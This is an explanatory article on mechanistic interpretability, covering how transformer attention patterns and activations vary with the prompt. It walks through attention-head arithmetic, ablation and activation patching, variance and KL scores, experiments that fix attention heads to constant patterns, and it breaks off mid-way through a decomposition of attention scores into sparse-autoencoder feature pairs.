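# How attention patterns and activations in transformers depend on the prompt and on each other

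## What changes inside a transformer when the prompt changes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Training fixes the network's weights, so the same weights process every prompt. The activations, which are the intermediate numbers between input and prediction, are computed anew for each prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, study both. They need to inspect a weight only once, but they can observe an activation only on a particular text, so they can't be sure how far their account of what a part of the model does holds for other texts. Input dependence is the extent to which a quantity inside the model changes when the text changes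 while positions and weights stay fixed.

### The residual stream

Each token enters the network as a vector called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from that model, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers can study its individual components.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Two types of layer alternate along it. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each position by itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in, so the vector at the end is a plain sum:

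final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A last matrix turns this vector into logits, one raw number per token in the vocabulary, and the logits give the probabilities. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their formulas for simplicity.)

At each position, a component in layer 8 therefore receives one vector that combines whatever layers 1 to 7 wrote there. Changing one word can alter activations throughout the network at that word's position and at later positions. Activations at earlier positions stay exactly the same because these models process text from left to right.

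### One attention head, step by step

GPT-2 Small has twelve attention heads in each of its twelve layers. Below, xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and uses them as follows.

1. The position that attends, the query side, yields a query vector, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ. Each position it can attend to, the key side, yields a key vector, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ. Only positions up to and including i count.
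2. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of the two, scaled by the length d of the vectors: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. Without the scaling, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, dot products grow with d and push the next step into a range where training signals all but vanish.
3. The softmax function turns scores into weights: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights from one position sum to one, and the table of all of them is the attention pattern.
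4. Each key-side position also yields a value vector, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. The head averages these with the weights it has just computed: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
5. The output, W_O rᵢ, goes into the residual stream at position i.

The four matrices act only in pairs. Substituting the first step into the second gives sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(W_Qᵀ W_K)xⱼ / √d, so a single combined matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. This matrix is called the QK circuit. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the split with a thought experiment. If we run an attention-only model, store its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, because all of the model's non-linearity comes from computing the attention patterns.

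An invented head with d = 4 reads three tokens, "Rome", "1960" and "where". The key of "Rome" is (2, 0, 0, 0), the key of "1960" is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the key of "where" is all zeros. The first coordinate can be thought of as standing for places and the second for dates. The query of "where" is (3, 0, 0, 0), so its scores are 6/2 = 3 for "Rome" and 0 for each of the others, and softmax gives attention weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Changing the last word to "when" changes the query to (0, 3, 0, 0) but leaves the head's parameters the same. The scores become 0, 3 and 0, and the 0.91 moves to "1960".

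Changing one token's key can also change how much attention another token receives. If we restore "where" and replace "1960" with "Milan", whose key is the same as that of "Rome", the score for "Rome" is still 3, but "Milan" now scores 3 as well, and the weight on "Rome" drops from 0.91 to 0.49. Each score depends only on a pair of positions, but each weight depends on the scores of all competing positions, so a token can lose attention even when neither the token nor its match with the query has changed. In a real model, the key of "Rome" may also depend on the words before it, because from the second layer on xⱼ contains whatever earlier heads wrote at position j.

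### Why a large weight is not a large contribution

A large attention weight does not necessarily mean that the token mattered, because the head sums weighted value vectors, and those vectors can differ in length. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1, by the arithmetic in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021).

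Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that this matters in practice. They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT, an earlier transformer that reads in both directions, and compared each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on [SEP], a marker that separates passages, and earlier work had noticed that altering those weights barely affected the predictions. The lengths explain why: for [SEP] the two quantities ran against each other, with a rank correlation of −0.69, and the product stayed small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. So the weights mislead most at a few special positions, and these are the ones that catch the eye in a plot. Elhage and colleagues describe such positions as a resting place for a head that has found no match, and they plot weights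 multiplied by value length instead. (In current models the resting place is usually the first token, known as an attention sink.)

Length is not the whole story either, since vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each token's weighted vector points along the total output oᵢ. Writing ṽⱼ for the value vector after multiplication by W_O, the contribution of token j is

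cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

that is, attention weight times relative length times alignment. The contributions sum to one, and some can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contributions over all tokens, and for 45% once they set the first token aside. Weight and alignment together reached 83% on the tokens after the first. These percentages partly reflect the definition, since the measure is by construction a product of the three factors. A better test is their removal experiment, in which they deleted the value vectors that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In four models, deletion by contribution did the most damage and deletion by raw attention weight the least.

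An attention head's pattern can stay the same across two prompts while its output changes, because the value vectors changed. The pattern can also change with almost no effect downstream, as when attention weight shifts between two tokens whose value vectors are both close to zero.

### Neurons

An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. In its simplest form a neuron has an input vector w_in, a bias b and an output vector w_out. Its activation is

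a = max(0, w_in · x + b)

and it adds a × w_out to the stream. With b = −2, a dot product of 1.5 gives an activation of 0, and a dot product of 5 gives 3. The neuron detects one direction, ignores it below a threshold, and above the threshold writes another direction in proportion. What it writes is always a multiple of the same vector. The prompt affects only the multiple.

Most recent models, including Llama, use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron as having two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and an activation of Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). Swish is a smoothed threshold. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, close to the input itself for large positive ones, and slightly below zero for moderately negative ones. The gate determines whether the neuron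 responds at all, and w_in · x determines how much and with which sign, so the neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Its activation is rarely exactly zero, so counting how often it "fires" requires a cutoff.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the prediction towards "John" in two unrelated contexts. It does so when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel.

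### Features

A neuron that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic, and for several years most of the field looked for other units because of such neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. If that is right, the natural unit is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs. Researchers call such a direction a feature and find features by training a second, smaller network on the activations of the first.

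A sparse autoencoder is the best-known kind. Given an activation vector x, it computes a long list of feature activations and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that grows with the feature activations. The penalty forces most entries of f to zero on any given token. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one feature.

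A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so it stands in for the layer instead of describing one point in the stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains why this is useful. A sparse-autoencoder feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, so tracing its influence through an MLP layer means dealing with each neuron's threshold at once, whereas a transcoder feature has only one threshold.

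Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea to features that read at one layer and write to all later ones. Their largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with on the order of a hundred active at a given token. They then traced which features feed into which on a single prompt. Because they froze the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads attended to those positions.

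In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLP layers with the best-performing features reproduced the most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts, so the features leave much of the model unexplained. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that a trained autoencoder gives one sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but it may not be the only one. Some researchers have returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread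 the early evidence for superposition altogether. Researchers have not settled on either unit, but features and neurons are both thresholded responses to a direction, and the same questions about dependence arise for both.

### Two running examples

Induction is the simplest task in which attention has to depend on the prompt's content. The prompt contains A B, then other material, then A again, and the model should predict B. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" appears early in the prompt and "Ada" appears again later, the model should predict "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model does this. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B now contains information about A. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current A and its keys from the copied information. The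 query matches best at B, and the OV circuit copies B into the prediction. The mechanism works even on a sequence of random tokens, as long as the sequence repeats in the same order. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token and does nothing.

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. In outline, one group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. Another group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), passes this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" rather than "John", with an average weight of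 0.59 on "Mary", and copy the name they attend to. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John", although only one token is different and all the positions are the same.

The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an exact-answer accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the task. This figure is lower because the model sometimes gives a third word a higher logit than either name.

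### Four senses of "depends"

Statements that some activation "depends on the context" or "varies" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

An attention pattern can vary across the positions of a prompt without depending on the input. A previous-token head attends from position 2 to position 1, from position 3 to position 2, and so on, so every row of its pattern is different. Yet an ideal head of this kind produces the same pattern for every text of the same length, which nobody can tell from a single prompt, however long.

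Input dependence means variation across prompts, and measuring it requires comparing the same position in texts with different content. Averages are not enough, because a head that gives a position a weight of 0.5 on every prompt has the same mean weight as a head that gives it 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest.

Two quantities may also be statistically associated, meaning that they vary together over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues found two groups of heads that act at the second "John": duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John", and induction heads, which attend to the word after it. The two groups will be active together in any set of prompts where only some repeat a name. In the circuit, they work in parallel and feed the same later heads, and the repeated name activates both. Joshi and colleagues warn that a correlation between A and B fits equally well with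 A causing B and with some third thing causing both.

B causally depends on A if changing A inside the network, while keeping the prompt the same, would change B. The effect of A on B can even be in the opposite direction to their association. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies small models trained on strings of brackets. Some of these models learn to follow a rule about nesting, and those whose attention patterns tracked the nesting were more likely to do so. But blocking those patterns could make the models follow the rule more often.

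### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers establish causal dependence by overwriting an activation during a run and seeing what changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, but what to put in its place is not obvious.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt behavior unrelated to the task. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average output of a name mover still conveys that a name comes next, but not which one. Resample ablation inserts the component's actual output on another prompt from the reference set, and repeats this for many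 prompts. Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, so the result depends on the choice of set.

Mean ablation and resample ablation can give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that mean ablation averages the activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects. Suppose a head's output z is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, and a later neuron computes max(0, z − 6). Mean ablation sets z to 5, so the neuron outputs 0. Under resample ablation, the neuron outputs 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2.

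In activation patching, researchers choose the replacement activation deliberately. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes, they pick two prompts that differ in one respect, run the model on the first and save its activations, then run it on the second with one saved activation copied in and measure how much the output changes. With the sentence about Mary and John, the second prompt could be the version in which Mary gives the drink. Both prompts have the same names in the same order and the same grammar, so if copying one head's output shifts the logit difference, that head carries information about who gives the drink. If the second prompt instead changes "Mary" to "Alice" throughout, patching finds the activations that carry the identity of the name.

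The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the altered prompt into the original (noising) tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two methods can give very different results. Suppose component C needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does nothing because the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, and noising either has no effect. Denoising alone would therefore miss A and B in the first case, and noising alone would miss them in the second.

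A positive patching result holds for the prompts tested and the score used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the usual assumptions behind causal claims from patching, including that the patch does not activate a parallel route that was previously inactive. This assumption fails in the indirect-object circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over.

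## How much attention patterns depend on the text

An attention head produces one attention pattern per text. For texts of the same length, these patterns are tables of the same size, so researchers can compare them entry by entry. Most heads fall between an ideal previous-token head, whose pattern never changes, and an induction head, whose pattern is different for almost every text.

### Variance and KL divergence

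The two scores in use both measure how far a head's patterns stray from their average. For N texts of T tokens, with A⁽ⁿ⁾ the pattern on text n and Ā the average of all N patterns, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, define them as

variance score = Σₙ Σᵢⱼ (A⁽ⁿ⁾ᵢⱼ − Āᵢⱼ)² / ((N − 1)T²)

KL score = Σₙ Σᵢ KL(A⁽ⁿ⁾ᵢ ‖ Āᵢ) / (NT)

The variance score is a mean squared deviation. The KL score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score applies this divergence to each row of a pattern and the same row of the average pattern. Both scores are zero only if every text gives the same pattern, but they can rank heads very differently.

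In an invented example, a concentrated head puts all of one row's weight on one of two positions, chosen at random with equal probability for each text. The average row is (0.5, 0.5). On every text, the actual row differs from the average by 0.5 in both positions, so the squared deviation is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The divergence of the actual row from the average is 1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2.

A diffuse head spreads its weight evenly over a random half of 100 positions. The average row is 0.01 everywhere, while the actual row is 0.02 at 50 positions and 0 at the rest. The two rows differ by 0.01 at every position, so the squared deviation is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The divergence is 50 × 0.02 × log(0.02/0.01), which is again log 2.

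The two heads depend on the text equally when measured by divergence, because the text rules out half of the positions in both cases. But the concentrated head depends on the text fifty times as much as the diffuse one when measured by squared deviation. Ranking heads by variance therefore makes diffuse heads look nearly constant.

Whether that is a fault or a merit depends on what the score is for. Suppose we want to know how much a head's output would change if we replaced the actual row with the average row. The change is Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Āⱼ)vⱼ. If the value vectors all have length L and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of this sum is L² times the squared deviation. The diffuse head's hundred small errors mostly cancel, so its low variance score is appropriate. But suppose the fifty positions that receive weight are the nouns of the text, and the value vectors of nouns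 share a component that other words lack. The average row then delivers half as much of that component as the actual row, and the same is true of a concentrated head that attends to whichever of two words is the noun. The errors no longer cancel, and the divergence, which is equal for the two heads, describes the change better.

### Position and content

An attention pattern can stay the same across texts if its scores come mainly from position. To encode position, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their positions as well as on the vectors themselves.

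In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, position and content come apart almost cleanly. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates each key there as a positional part plus a part that depends on the token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this sum becomes a product in the weights:

Aᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

Gibson calls the numbers pᵢ the positional kernel. They are the weights the head would give if all tokens were the same. The factor cᵢ depends on the token at position i. If the kernel is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the token factors are equal, the head's weights equal the kernel. If the third token has a factor of 4 and the others have 1, the weights become 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. For the six heads Gibson analyses, the approximation typically moved only 5% of the attention to different positions. Some kernels in this layer decay slowly with distance, others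 cover only nearby positions, and the rest are almost uniform.

In later layers, a key contains whatever earlier heads wrote at its position, so no such formula is available. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that works in any layer. The test keeps the query fixed and shuffles the key vectors among the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on that prompt if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolically if the scores move with the key vectors. The paper proves that a head can do both only by attending uniformly, because the variance of the scores across positions is at most the sum of the mean squared changes under the two kinds of shuffling.

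To measure real attention heads, researchers gave Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, prompts listing 256 people and their favourite colours. They then swapped blocks of the prompt and checked whether attention stayed in place (positional) or followed the text (symbolic). Symbolic heads relied on the slowly rotating coordinates, which are barely affected by distance, while positional heads relied on moderately fast ones. Reliance on the fastest coordinates was associated with high positional and symbolic scores, and so with nearly uniform attention.

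A positional head in this sense can still depend on the text, because the test never changes the query. A head could attend to the previous token for some query tokens and to the first token for others, and still pass as positional every time. In GPT-2's first layer, however, Gibson found that the kernels depend only weakly on the current token. A pattern can also stay constant because of regularities that most texts share. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) examines a head with an almost perfectly smooth diagonal pattern, whose consecutive queries have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Mildly scrambling the order of the queries, with the rotary encoding still on, added spikes in unpredictable places. The diagonal therefore came from the position encoding together with the slow change of the queries, and a text that made the queries change abruptly could disturb it.

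### Replacing a pattern with its average

The average pattern provides a more direct test. Researchers overwrite a head's pattern with Ā on every text and measure how much worse the model gets. The head still averages the value vectors of the current text, so this intervention removes less than the mean ablation described earlier, which overwrites the head's whole output. As Li and colleagues show, no other constant pattern comes closer to the real ones, whether the distance is squared error or the divergence in the KL score. For any constant pattern P, the mean squared error is

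error(P) = error(Ā) + ‖P − Ā‖² / T²

and error(Ā) is the quantity that the variance score estimates.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, applied this test, which they called PAPA, to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. All three are encoders, a kind of model used mainly to classify text. They froze each model's weights and trained a small classifier on its activations for six English tasks, including classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding names. Scores fell by 8% on average when every head used a constant pattern. Making only half of the heads constant usually made little difference and sometimes improved scores. Models that originally scored higher lost more, which Hassid and colleagues take as a hint that using input-dependent attention well is part of what makes a model good.

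Some of these tasks hardly need attention, which makes the 8% figure less remarkable. Hassid and colleagues also ran the smaller version of RoBERTa with every attention pattern set to zero, so that no information moved between positions. It still scored 0.80 on sentiment, compared with 0.87 for the average patterns and 0.91 for the original model. On grammaticality, where word order and agreement matter, it scored 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the average patterns and 0.47 for the original model.

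The models' performance also dropped much more on predicting masked words, the task they were pretrained on. Log perplexity (the average loss per predicted token) started at around 2 and rose by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues suggest that the models are so specialised in this task that any change to the architecture makes them worse at it. They point to ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already far worse at predicting masked words, so its performance had less room to fall.

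### Fixing a quarter of the heads during training

Li and colleagues extended the test to decoders, the models that generate text, and kept training them after the replacement. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, since a head with a constant pattern needs no queries, keys or softmax. Their smaller model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and they trained it on 2.46 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096. Halfway through training, they measured every head's patterns on 32 sequences, ranked the heads by variance score and gave a constant pattern to the 36 with the lowest scores, a quarter of the total. All other weights continued to train, including the W_V and W_O of those 36 heads.

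They fitted each average pattern with a compact formula:

P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)

Here α(j) is a preference for the absolute position j, such as the first token in a head that uses it as an attention sink. The term ρ(i − j) is a preference for the distance i − j, and Z(i) makes each row sum to one. The formula has no term for the token, so it keeps only the positional part of a split like Gibson's. It uses 8,192 numbers, compared with 8.4 million in the full table. At the midpoint of one run, the formula matched the average patterns of 118 of the 144 heads to within 0.2 nats of divergence per row (one bit is 0.69 nats). Training with the fitted patterns instead of the exact averages changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

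Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The models with 36 fixed heads ended with perplexity 0.77% higher than models with ordinary attention throughout. In a model with 1 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51%, though Li and colleagues trained that model only once. Fixing half of the heads raised perplexity by 2.5% in the smaller model and 2.0% in the larger. The increase also shrank as texts got longer, from 0.77% at 4,096 tokens to 0.45% at 16,384.

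In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads mattered. Giving low-variance heads a constant pattern raised perplexity by 0.66%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, raised it by 1.28%, so the variance score does identify heads that are easier to fix. Deleting the low-variance heads altogether raised perplexity by 0.81%, so most of the improvement over fixing random heads came from choosing the right heads, and a smaller part from letting them keep a constant pattern. When each model had the same training time instead of the same number of tokens, deletion did better than constant patterns (0.11% against 0.46%) because a model without those heads trains faster.

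The low-variance heads were mostly in the early layers, with 21 to 24 of the 36 in the first four, and their attention was diffuse. They gave 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Attention sinks can also make a pattern constant, but they don't explain these heads, which gave the first token only 0.02% of their attention. Much of the link between low variance and diffuse attention comes from the bias of the variance score itself. But the score isn't only measuring diffuseness, since among heads in the same layer with equally diffuse attention, replacing those with lower variance still tended to do less harm, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

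Selecting heads by KL divergence, which lacks this bias, gave worse models. With 4,096-token texts and a quarter of the heads replaced, performance fell by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% when heads were selected by variance. Selection by variance also did better in the other five comparisons of text length and replacement rate. The gap was wider in Qwen3-4B, an existing Alibaba model that Li and colleagues tested on five tasks without retraining. Fixing 10% of its heads lowered mean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points with selection by variance and 3.3 points with selection by divergence. At 20%, the losses were 1.8 and 12.1 points. At 30%, accuracy fell even with selection by variance, by 4.8 points on average and 11 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

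At the 10% rate, the heads chosen by variance had a higher median divergence than those chosen by divergence (0.58 nats against 0.30). So the heads whose attention depended more on the text, as measured by divergence, were easier to replace. Li and colleagues do not establish why. This result would occur if small errors cancel out in diffuse heads, in which case variance predicts the damage to the output better than it measures dependence on the text.

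### Replaceable heads can still use content

The small increase in perplexity depends on further training after the heads are fixed, so these numbers don't show that a quarter of a model's heads ignore the text. When Li and colleagues fixed the heads' patterns anywhere between 25% and 60% of the way through training, final perplexity rose by about 0.7%, compared with 8.17% when they waited until training was over and the model could not adapt. In the runs where they fixed the patterns at the midpoint, perplexity was 5.1% higher just after the change and 0.67% higher at the end. The finished model had been using the part of those patterns that varies with the text, but a model can learn to do without it if the patterns are fixed early enough.

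Retraining can even make up for patterns unrelated to the originals. As a control, Li and colleagues drew the preferences α and ρ at random. In the same 36 heads, random preferences left the model about 0.77% worse after retraining, compared with 0.66% for the fitted averages. The averages did better at every rate and time they tried, but the difference is so small that a good final result is weak evidence of what the heads were doing before.

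Testing heads one at a time can also underestimate the effect of replacing many together. Replacing a single low-variance head at the midpoint raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. Thirty-six such increases add up to about 2%, but replacing all 36 heads together raised perplexity by 5.1%.

Even a head with a truly constant pattern passes on information about the text through its value vectors. Gibson's six first-layer heads are a useful example. Their kernels decay slowly and their token factors vary little, so the softmax denominator stays fairly stable, and their combined output is close to a weighted sum with one fixed contribution per word. One neuron in the same layer uses this sum to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "London" push it one way, and "color", "center" and "Texas" push it the other. Gibson found such neurons from the weights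 and a single sample text. The approximation is weaker for three of the heads, which emphasise common function words to varying degrees, and two of these had unusual denominators on program code.

A head with a constant pattern can still be important. An induction head, for instance, needs a previous-token head to find its target, and the previous-token head's pattern hardly depends on the text. Li and colleagues also found that the most constant heads were not always the least important when they compared two ways of choosing heads to delete. In models that had trained for longer, with a perplexity of 22.56, deleting the 36 heads with the lowest variance raised perplexity to 23.02. Keeping those heads but making their patterns constant raised it to 22.92, and deleting the 36 heads whose outputs had the least effect on the loss raised it to 22.87. The two sets of 36 had 19 to 21 heads in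 common.

### Models trained with constant or random patterns

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, removed input dependence from the start of training instead. They trained 500-million-parameter models in which the queries and keys came from one fixed passage of web text, whatever the actual input was. The models could still learn their attention patterns, but each pattern was the same for every input. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 79.1 with these constant patterns in all layers, 38.5 with them in every other layer, and 38.1 with ordinary attention.

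The mixed model's near-equality with the ordinary model did not hold on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from the wider context. Its perplexity there was 355, compared with 134 for the ordinary model, although accuracy fell only from 22.9% to 20.3%. A related model, which used constant patterns from random vectors and ordinary attention only in the last layer, kept a comparable Wikipedia perplexity, but its LAMBADA accuracy dropped to zero. Average loss over all tokens can therefore obscure the failures that matter most for this question, because many tokens are predictable from their neighbours and only some require a search through the text.

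Xue and colleagues also let the queries and keys depend on the input, but only through the raw token embeddings. When every layer had this restriction, perplexity on Wikipedia was 79.9, no better than with constant patterns. One reason may be that raw embeddings contain no information about the preceding token, so induction heads cannot form.

An ordinary transformer has both attention patterns that vary with the text and trained query and key weights. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* In their Frozen-QK model, W_Q and W_K keep their random starting values, but the patterns still vary with the text because the residual stream that feeds these matrices does. In their MixiT model, each layer mixes positions with one random table that never changes. In the retrieval task in the table below, the model is given up to 30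 pairs of symbols and must then produce the partner of one of them.

| Model | Patterns vary with the text | W_Q and W_K trained | Log perplexity on Wikipedia text | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | 2.78 | 100% |
| Frozen-QK | yes | no | 3.07 | 97.0% |
| MixiT | no | none | 3.73 | 11.2% |

Random query and key weights were enough for induction heads to form, since the other weights could learn to write useful vectors into the stream. MixiT, whose attention doesn't depend on the text at all, failed at retrieval, but it matched or beat the ordinary model at adding numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and classifying reviews as positive or negative (92.6% against 90.6%). How much a model needs input-dependent attention therefore varies greatly with the task. The comparison between MixiT and the other models is imperfect, because MixiT also lacks softmax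 and rotary encoding, and its random tables contain negative numbers, which attention patterns never do.

### Sorting a head's patterns into clusters

A variance or KL score gives one number per head, so a head that switches between two patterns can get the same score as one whose pattern differs slightly on every text. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to tell such cases apart by sorting patterns into groups. They used StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The inputs were 256 tokens long and came from ten kinds of completion task in real Java files, plus an eleventh set of random tokens.

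Katzy and colleagues treated each attention pattern as an image and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts. They then used the model to summarise each pattern as 512 numbers and clustered the roughly 110,000 patterns from each head. Most heads in the 3B model had only a few clusters. Many heads in the 7B model had more, especially in the later layers, but fewer heads in the 15B model were this varied. On random tokens, most of the recognisable shapes disappeared. Some heads still showed a diagonal, but the square blocks seen on real code did not appear, so at least those blocks depend on the content.

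The clusters also weakly predict whether the model's completion is correct. A classifier that saw only which cluster each head fell into judged this with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, on samples where half of the completions were correct. Silencing a small number of the heads that most influenced the classifier corrected more completions than it made wrong, for a net gain of up to 271 in 2,000. Silencing several hundred made all the correct completions wrong.

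A head with few clusters can have a high variance score. The vision model groups patterns by overall shape, so diagonals in different places can fall into the same cluster, and an induction head could count as having a single pattern while attending to different positions on every text. A head with many clusters can also have a low variance score. Katzy and colleagues took logarithms of the weights before training because the vision model could not reconstruct patterns from the raw values. On a log scale, a change from 0.0001 to 0.001 is as large as a change from 0.1 to 1, so two clusters may differ mainly in weights too small to have much effect on the head's output.

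## Which features make a head attend to a token

A variance score or a count of clusters measures how much a head's attention pattern changes with the text, but does not identify which words or meanings change it. To find those, researchers examine the attention scores from which the attention weights are computed. Each score depends on only two residual-stream vectors, and researchers can split both into labelled features.

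### The score as a sum over feature pairs

The score for a query-side vector x and a key-side vector y is s = xᵀWy / √d, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. So if x and y are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum with one term for every pairing of a part of x with a part of y.

A sparse autoencoder supplies the parts:

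x = Σ_a f_a u_a + b + e

y = Σ_c g_c u_c + b + e′

Here f_a and g_c are feature activations, u_a and u_c are the directions of those features, b is a bias vector that is the same at every position, and e and e′ are the errors that the autoencoder leaves. Multiplying out gives

s = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c S_ac (feature pairs)

  + Σ_c g_c bᵀWu_c / √d (query-side bias with key-side features)

  + Σ_a f_a u_aᵀWb / √d (query-side features with key-side bias)

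  + bᵀWb / √d (bias with bias)

  + all terms that contain e or e′

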